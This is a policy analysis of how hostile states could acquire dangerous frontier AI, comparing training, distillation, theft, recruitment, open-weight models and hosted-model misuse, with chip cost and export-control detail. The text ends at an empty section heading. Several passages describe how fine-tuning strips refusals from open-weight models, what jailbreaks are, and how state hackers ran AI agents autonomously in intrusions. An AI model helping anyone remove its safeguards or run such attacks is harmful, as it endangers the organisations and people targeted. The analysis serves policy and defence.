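# How hostile states could obtain dangerous frontier AI capabilities: the routes compared

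## What a state needs in order to have a dangerous AI capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies make the strongest ones. A model that writes software well can also help break into computer networks, and one that knows a lot of biology may help someone make a biological weapon. Governments that lack these abilities have six ways to get them. They can train their own model, train one on the outputs of a rival's model, steal a finished model, recruit people who work on one, remove the protections from a model that anyone can download, or misuse a model that a foreign company offers online. In nearly all public writing on this subject, a "hostile" state means one hostile to the United States and its allies.

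### The ingredients of a model

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, in which each weight is the strength of a connection between units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so the final weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers to run them has the model, even if someone else made it.

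Producing good weights takes data, compute (processing power, mostly specialised chips), algorithmic insights and staff. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples, largely from the internet. They then pre-train the model, which is the expensive part. Bengio and colleagues describe pre-training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, with less compute and much more human labour. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

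The value of algorithmic insights is harder to estimate. These are the methods and know-how that make training work, as distinct from the resulting weights, and they include knowledge of what failed. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how companies develop their most advanced models. A researcher who has worked on one therefore knows things that a foreign government cannot look up.

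Running one copy of a finished model (inference) takes only a tiny fraction of the chips used to train it. The compute needed grows with use, though, and newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute per answer than earlier models. A government would need little hardware to run one copy that helps a few analysts, but it would need a data centre to run thousands of copies that probe foreign networks day and night.

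Much policy concentrates on training because producing a dangerous model takes a large industrial project, while a person can copy the finished model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats training as much easier to restrain than inference. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody has yet found a way to verify that a holder has deleted its copies.

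To hack with a model's weights, a state also needs scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and carry out long tasks. Scaffolding seems to spread faster than the models do. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that ran attacks largely autonomously. Ten months later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company reported the same way of working among every class of attacker it had investigated, and noted that publicly available software now reproduces much of the scaffolding.

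### Ways of getting at someone else's model

A hosted model stays on its developer's or a cloud company's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Some companies offer something in between, such as letting customers adjust a hosted model without giving them its weights.

The adjustment is usually fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, but the same process can remove a model's reluctance to help with an attack. Safeguards are all the measures that limit misuse: training a model to refuse, automatic filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. On a hosted model they can all operate together, since every request passes through the supplier's computers.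 A downloaded model comes with only the safeguards trained into its weights, and Bengio and colleagues find that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models much more easily than from closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that researchers have studied defences for open-weight models less, and that attackers have more ways to attack them.

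A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, without changing the model's weights. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and downloaded models, but a host that notices one can issue a fix for all its users at once.

Distillation is training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward, since it requires a stronger model to imitate, but it can speed up the spread of what closed models can do.

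The six routes therefore differ in what they give a state and in what it must still obtain.

| Route | What the state gains | What it must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Training its own model | Weights, and the experience of having made them | Everything: chips, data, staff, insights, money |
| Distillation from a rival | Weights of its own that imitate the rival's model | A base model, chips, and enough access to the rival's model |
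| Theft of weights | The rival's finished model | Chips to run it and engineers who can make it work |
| Recruitment of insiders | Algorithmic insights, perhaps also weights or access | Whatever the recruit cannot carry, above all chips |
| Open-weight models without safeguards | A finished model, some months behind the best | Chips to run it and a little fine-tuning |
| Misuse of hosted models | Use of a strong model, for as long as the supplier permits it | Accounts, and a way to avoid notice |

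How hard theft is depends on the developer's defences, which RAND, an American research organisation, grades on a five-step scale from SL1 to SL5.

### Which capabilities count as dangerous

*The Closing Window* calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can cause large-scale harm directly, if it can automate AI research far enough to lead to such a model, or if someone could modify it to do either. Under the last condition, a model that refuses to help with an attack still counts as dangerous if modest further training would make it comply.

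Most of the discussion concerns three capabilities: cyberattack, help with biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research. Unlike the other two, automated research does no harm by itself, but it could make up for staff and insights that a government lacks and so help it develop other capabilities sooner.

The public evidence on weapons consists mostly of risks that developers could not rule out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Whether a model can help novices reveals little about whether it can help governments, which can employ trained scientists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) highlights a more relevant admission by Anthropic that, after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently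 rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might assist "moderately-resourced state programs" in developing weapons of mass destruction. This falls far short of showing that the model would help them. Anthropic's September 2026 report does list biological misuse among seven areas in which the company disrupted activity, so real attempts are now documented.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues, whose sources run to December 2025, count cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical support, whereas the case for some other risks rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Evidence has accumulated quickly since then. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who used AI to work faster on reconnaissance, deception and malware. The May edition described "industrial-scale" use, and the November edition described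 attackers who had moved on to frameworks in which several AI agents act autonomously. TrendAI (2026), a security vendor, reported that states used AI in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier half-year it had tracked. In one case linked to China, an AI agent explored a victim's network and moved through it independently.

Much of this evidence comes from firms that sell AI or security and choose what to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found, and are not typical. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. The cases show that states do these things, but people outside the companies cannot tell from them how often.

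Harm does not always require a frontier model. Anthropic's report also covers governments that used Claude for surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) pointed out that all of those cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the company's more powerful Fable or Mythos class. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that single employees or contractors were automating work that had once required teams of analysts. A state with more data on its citizens than its staff can read gains a lot even from a less powerful model.

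### States and companies

News coverage tends not to distinguish between three kinds of actor. The first is a state acting through its intelligence services, its armed forces, or contractors under its orders. The second is a company acting for its own commercial reasons while its government knows and lets it continue, perhaps hoping to share in the result. The third is a company acting without its government's knowledge.

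According to a Reuters story in ThePrint, Anthropic's September report accused the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek of using Claude's outputs to train their own models, and also described hackers whose methods matched those of a Russian espionage group. An allegation that a company copied a model is not in itself evidence that its government ordered the copying or knew of it. Google's findings from late 2025 also suggest that states and companies were doing different things. According to Security Affairs' article *Google*, state-backed groups had not breached frontier models, and the attempts to clone them came from private firms and researchers.

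The distinction between a company's model and the state's affects which remedies work. Lawsuits, trade restrictions and account bans can hurt a company that wants foreign customers, but they matter much less to an intelligence service. The distinction also affects how soon a capability reaches the people who would use it as a weapon, because the government must first obtain the commercial model. The size of that step varies by country. Russia's new AI law puts domestic models under state control, as Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026) describes, and under such a law the state may get a company's model with little more than a delay.

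Telling the actors apart is also getting harder. Anthropic linked its Russian case to a state through the operators' methods, their choice of targets, a Russian-speaking member and earlier public reporting. It also warned that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because one person with a good model can sustain a campaign that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

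### What is on record about Russia, North Korea and Iran

Most of the public literature is American, and most of it concerns China. The US intelligence community called China "the most capable competitor" in AI in its 2026 threat assessment, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The companies that publish the most detailed misuse reports are also American. Less has been published about the other three states, and for each of them it is more about using models than building them.

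Russia has the most developed industry of the three. Huxiu's commentary *消失的大国* (2026) describes a self-contained market in which the internet company Yandex and the bank Sberbank offer their own large models. It says they are held back by the emigration of top researchers, supercomputers that have dropped out of the world's top hundred, and domestic chip plants that can mass-produce only at 90 to 180 nanometres, far behind the state of the art. Russian industry participants at a security conference in September 2026 agreed that Russia already trails the United States and China and that the gap will widen for lack of computing power, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»: неравный доступ к вычислительным мощностям* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), citing the newspaper *Kommersant*, reports that businesses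 are turning to Chinese models, which are cheaper and can run on Russian infrastructure.

The group in Anthropic's report used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, before the company shut the activity down. Martin identifies the group as Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. That service apparently decided that using a hosted American model was worth the risk of exposure.

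North Korea appears to have built its first chatbot, which answers science and technology questions in Korean and English, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), citing 38 North, a think tank that follows the country. Nothing about the product suggests a frontier model, but suspected North Korean hackers are already using AI. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports Google's finding that one suspected group combined AI-enabled deception with abuse of AI coding assistants in several intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a belief that AI also helped in a very large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

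Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reported that the Iranian government-backed group APT42 had used generative AI to search for official email addresses, a fairly basic task. By December 2026 concern had grown, and Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, reported that researchers had found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure.

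### Six yardsticks

To compare the routes, we need to know what each costs, how long it takes, how capable a model it can deliver, how far it frees the state from its supplier, how visible it is to defenders, and whether anyone can revoke the state's access.

Of these requirements, money is the most misleading if one counts only the cost of acquiring the model. Downloading or stealing a model costs little or nothing compared with the hundreds of millions spent on training a leading one, but its new owner still has to pay for the chips and electricity to use it at scale. Published figures usually cover only part of the total. For time, two intervals matter. The first is how long the state takes to obtain the model, and the second is the lag between a capability's appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival by another route. A model that takes hours to download may have capabilities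 that leading closed models had months earlier.

The highest capability a state can reach depends on where it gets the model. Distillation relies on a teacher model, open-weight models offer only the capabilities their developers chose to release plus whatever fine-tuning adds, and theft could in principle deliver a model that its owner has never offered to the public. Being a few months behind the latest models may matter a great deal to a government whose targets use them for defense, but probably not to one that wants to read its citizens' messages.

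A state can be more or less independent of its AI supplier. A Russian firm that runs a Chinese model on its own machines doesn't need the Chinese developer's servers, but it still relies on the developer to release new versions. A hosted model offers the least independence because the supplier can change it, restrict it or see how the customer uses it.

That last point also makes the use of hosted models visible. Anthropic could describe the Russian operation in such detail because much of the work ran through its own service. Had the same people used a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company would have had a record of it, and defenders would have had to rely on traces left in the victims' networks. This also skews the evidence, because public reports mostly cover the routes that leave records with American companies. A shortage of reports about the other routes is therefore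 weak evidence that states are not using them.

The routes differ most sharply in how easily access can be withdrawn. A company can ban an account immediately, although a determined user may come back under another name. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy essay, observes that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can keep using and sharing it. Stolen weights would be just as hard to recall, and the developer might not even know they had been stolen.

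## Training a frontier model from scratch

If a state trains its own model, no foreign company can close its account or withhold the next version, but the state has to supply everything that goes into the model.

### What goes into a model

Specialised chips are the largest cost of developing a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on the limits of national AI programmes, attributes roughly half to two-thirds of development cost to them and a further quarter to half to research staff. The chips also need buildings, cooling and electricity. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about what a large nuclear reactor produces, requires nearly $40 billion of capital, and its equipment loses value fast because better chips keep coming out.

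Training also uses very large quantities of data. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

Before the final training run of a model, developers test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's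 $216 million. These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computing.

A state that starts late might avoid some of this expense. It can learn from publications, rumours and the leaders' own products which ideas work, and skip the rest. If so, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

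### How analysts estimate the cost of a run

The basic sum is chip-hours multiplied by the price of a chip-hour, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Developers often keep their chip-hours secret. Analysts then start from the number of calculations that the training needed, which they can estimate from the size of the model and the amount of data. Denain and Wu use this formula:

Cost = calculations ÷ (peak calculations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

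Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for the main part of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The estimated cost is almost five times higher at the least favourable end of both ranges than at the most favourable, so estimates for secretive companies are accurate only to within a factor of a few.

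Another way to estimate the cost suits companies that own their chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life, charges the final training run for the share of that life it used, and adds the cost of electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost OpenAI $40 million and Gemini Ultra cost Google $30 million, and the cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

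### The DeepSeek-V3 figure

The best-known training cost is for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company reported 2,664,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chip for pre-training, 119,000 for an extension that let the model handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which puts the cost of all 2,788,000 chip-hours at $5.576 million. Pre-training took less than two months on its cluster of 2,048 chips.

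The reported 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicted about 2.5 million. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million was lower than the reported cost because it assumed cheaper chip-hours. Its count of calculations implies that DeepSeek's chips ran at 19% to 29% of peak speed, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, which is within Denain and Wu's range.

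The dispute is over what the $5.576 million covers. The figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove one component at a time to see what it contributes, according to DeepSeek's report. It also leaves out salaries and the work on DeepSeek's R1 models, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning during post-training. The figure is based on rental prices, but a government with nobody to rent from would have to buy the chips and build the data centre before training could start. The figure would also miss the value of any data taken from American models. Much of China's apparent progress rests on this practice, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner in a joint inquiry, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

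The $5.6 million is therefore the rental price of repeating the last step, for someone who already knows how. Other published chip-hour figures show how much that knowledge matters. Most of the figures below come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, and the Llama figure is from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

| Model | Developer | Chip-hours | Type of chip |
|---|---|---|---|
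| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 2.8 million | H800 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | 30.8 million | H100 |
| gpt-oss 120B | OpenAI, United States | 2.1 million | H100 |
| Apertus 70B | Public institutions, Switzerland | about 6 million | H200 |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | Public programme, Singapore | about 76,000 | H100 and H200 |

Meta used eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek, on better chips, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* finds that its model performed no better. The Swiss team used twice DeepSeek's chip-hours to train a model with about a tenth as many weights. SEA-LION's figure is extremely low because its developers adapted Meta's Llama to South-East Asian languages instead of training a model from scratch.

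### What leading models and laboratories spend

Estimates for the newest models are much higher. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database, shows that the cost of the most expensive run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4's release and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* also puts 2026 programmes in the hundreds of millions, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Those projections may be somewhat high. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have raised the record cost about eighteenfold between GPT-4's release and July 2026, compared with the roughly tenfold rise that Poleg shows.

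Part of the reason may be that spending has shifted from the final training run to other parts of development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but probably more for developing the model as a whole. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Laboratories' total budgets are therefore a better guide to what the frontier costs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as showing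 compute commitments of roughly $800 billion.

The same contrast appears on a smaller scale at MiniMax. The company reported that the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes, cost $530,000. Its research compute over the four quarters to September 2025 cost $141 million. A government that bases its budget on the reported cost of a single training stage will run out of money very early.

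### How close China's industry has come

The most careful public measurement of what a rival national industry can do comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the successor to V3, and found it to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

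CAISI tested the models on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To give each model a single score, it assumed that model *i* solves task *j* with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It then fitted this formula to all the results. V4 scored about as high as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

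On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times V4's odds.

V4's scores varied widely around the average, and cybersecurity, the field that matters most for hacking, was one of its weakest. V4 solved 32% of the cybersecurity tasks (CAISI's estimate from a subset), while Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. In mathematics V4 was within a few points of the best. DeepSeek's report had placed V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests, since its suite included private ones that no developer could have trained on. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but it fixed the suite before seeing any results,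 which makes it harder to dismiss the finding as picked to favor American companies.

The eight-month gap is limited evidence about this route. CAISI compared only released models, and American laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. V4 may also have been trained partly on the outputs of American models, in which case it does not show how far China can get without them.

The gap may since have narrowed in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in that field. The two House committees go further, writing that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead in cybersecurity "no longer holds". They rely partly on an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier.

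### The chip controls in force in December 2026

The United States tries to slow this route by restricting chip exports. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, decides who may receive them. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the policy from 2022, when the Biden administration began to require licences for advanced chips bound for China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States.

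BIS put this into practice in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now considers licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and they require the buyer to screen its users so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explained in June that the licence requirement applies to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the firm itself is located elsewhere. The embargoed countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea.

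Until November 2026, export controls left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on the same chip in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

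The rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that gives "significant" compute to companies from the embargoed countries. Several linked data centres count as one. The rule also applies when an owner changes the use of chips it already has. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face further restrictions. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because BIS fears chips sold there will end up in China. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt from this requirement.

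"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. One H800 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had 2,048, so the rule would have applied to a customer who rented it. The rule does not apply to small customers.

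The controls hinder training, which ties up thousands of linked chips for weeks, much more than running a finished model. CAISI ran V4 on H200 and B200 chips, and Chinese customers can now seek licences for the H200. Running models is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of the underlying chips grew 2.6 times. The controls will have little effect on an intelligence service that wants a few dozen copies of a model, but they will constrain a country that wants to serve millions of users or run very many agents at once.

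### Smuggling, rented chips and Chinese chips

There is now substantial public evidence that restricted chips reach China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. Some of its evidence comes from public trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it sends them, so the gap suggests that servers are travelling through other countries. Many of those could be ordinary servers, which are legal, but goods arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers are that expensive. From these statistics, the firm counts at least $11 billion of trade in 2026.

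Those two estimates differ considerably. At nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, 1.5 gigawatts of complete data centres would cost about $60 billion. Some of the gap is explained by the years of smuggling before 2026 and by data centres costing more than their chips, but much of the larger estimate must still come from SemiAnalysis's private sources. The firm sells such data to investors, so outsiders should treat the 1.5 gigawatts as informed but unconfirmed.

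Chip smuggling has drawn scrutiny in Congress. ABC News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about it at a Senate hearing on 3 December. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore, to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation.

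Renting computing power seems to have been at least as important as smuggling for some companies. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax does all its research on cloud services and that Z.ai relies mainly on computing from other firms, although the stock-market documents they used do not establish how much of it was abroad. The November rule has already disrupted this market. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of that firm's findings, reports that companies have delayed or cancelled AI cloud deals worth $12.58 billion since the rule appeared, and that the firm expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models overseas. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, a gap that only the government can close.

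China's own chips are the hardest part to assess. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues on an investors' site that the controls may give Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market, which subsidies never could. But a training programme is limited by how many good chips they can make, and a protected market is not evidence of that. ABC News notes that only a few companies can manufacture chips of this kind and that the special memory they need is scarce everywhere. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories.

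### Whether the controls slow China

Export controls on advanced chips appear to constrain Chinese AI developers. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites a 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek has an interest in getting the bans lifted, but its competitors' accounts are consistent with the complaint. Z.ai spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on research compute over a whole year. Chip smuggling is also evidence, because nobody would take such risks for chips they could replace at home.

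People who doubt the export controls cite DeepSeek's V3, which matched models trained with far more computing. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but poorer memory and slower connections between chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from this that controls cannot completely stop a country from building models near the frontier, because better methods make up for missing hardware. Z.ai is further evidence, since it made the strongest open-weight model for hacking despite being on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence.

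This is weaker evidence against the controls than it may seem, because few of their defenders expect them to stop China completely, and they could still slow it down. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* also found that V3 followed the usual relation between computing power and model size. DeepSeek used its chips well but still needed them, and with more chips it could have trained a bigger model by the same methods.

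Neither side can show what would have happened without the controls. The controls have never been tight, so the eight-month lag shows what China achieves under leaky ones. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, Chinese laboratories had many smuggled chips as well as rented ones. Without any controls, the lag would probably still exist, since followers usually trail leaders, but it might be shorter. The evidence fits the view that scarce chips limit how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many users it can serve more than they limit the quality of its best model. If that is right, the controls do more to hold back large-scale use and the search for new methods than to deny a state one capable model. The November rule may provide a better test, but only after the February deadline.

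### Which states could take this route

Only the United States and China now train models at or near the frontier. Of the states that American writers call hostile, China is therefore the only one for which this route already works, and its models come from companies, not from the security services. The Chinese example also suggests that training models some months behind the frontier costs much less than training at the frontier. Many governments could afford Z.ai's $216 million of research compute, but they would find it harder to acquire many experienced researchers, steady access to chips, and years of earlier models to build on. DeepSeek, for example, had tested V3's main design in its predecessor, V2, before V3's two-month training run began.

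Russia comes next, a long way behind. Its companies are short of computing power and modern chips, and the November rule now covers the foreign data centres where they might have rented more. Iran and North Korea face the same restrictions and have smaller industries. North Korea's hackers may have stolen enough cryptocurrency to pay for a V3-sized training run, but there is no record of anyone selling the country a cluster to do it on.

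Switzerland's Apertus shows that a small, rich and friendly country can train a respectable model of its own on 4,096 good chips, though one well short of the frontier. Judging by chip-hours, a government that mainly wants a capable model soon would do better to adapt an existing one, as Singapore did. Adapting Llama to make SEA-LION took about a fortieth of the chip-hours that DeepSeek used for V3, though the result depends on what Meta had chosen to release.

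## Training on the outputs of a rival's model

The developers of SEA-LION could adapt Llama because Meta lets anyone download it. The strongest American models stay on their developers' computers, but a customer can still collect the models' answers and train another model on them. American officials and AI companies say that Chinese developers have done this on a very large scale since late 2024, and Beijing calls the accusations groundless.

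### How answers carry ability

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of those probabilities. If the teacher gives the word *w* the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

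−Σ p(w) log q(w)

The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Nathan Lambert explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that customers of a hosted model cannot train a student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, because they see only the words the teacher picked. The student instead trains to make −log q(w) small for each of those words, where q(w) is the probability it gives to word w. Since the teacher picks w with probability p(w), the average over many examples comes out about the same as the full sum over all possible words. A student learns little from one answer but a great deal from millions, though only about the kinds of questions somebody asked.

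A rival model's answers are more useful for training when they include the steps that led to them. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, told Reuters that it is much harder to teach a model the reasoning behind an answer than the answer itself. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing customers the reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation. The rival's model can also score the answers of the model being trained, and those scores can be used to improve it.

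A useful set of training examples can be small. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. Reuters found this case among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents it reviewed for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to companies short of computing power because a single expensive query can be useful many times.

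### What the student does not get

The student's developer learns none of the methods used to build the teacher. Adding a stronger model's answers to the training data can also make a student worse, and Lambert writes that researchers often cannot predict which teacher will help.

The biggest limit on this route comes from the way developers now finish training their models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes two stages. The developer first trains the model on worked examples, often another model's, to give it a "cold start" in reasoning. The developer then uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In this stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, because it learns badly from another model's. The essay attributes most of the gains to this second stage, where the hard part is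 building a wide variety of problems and checkers that the model cannot fool.

Distillation also requires access to the teacher model's outputs, so it cannot copy a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying on distillation too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### An ordinary practice

Nearly everyone in the industry uses distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Frontier companies routinely use it to make small, cheap models from their large ones, as Anthropic acknowledged when it accused Chinese companies of abusing the technique. Lambert calls synthetic data, or training examples written by a model, arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day. He helped build Olmo 3, an open American model whose developers used millions of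 chip-hours to generate such data.

American and Chinese companies train on the outputs of each other's models. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article by the investor Sequoia, the American company Thinking Machines used data from the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. This was lawful, since Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights and permits such use. Doing the same with GPT or Claude would break a contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems.

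Distillation itself is not illegal. The American complaint is that companies opened accounts under false pretences and ignored the terms of service. Critics have mocked the complaint because American developers also trained on other people's work. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

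### The accusations of 2026

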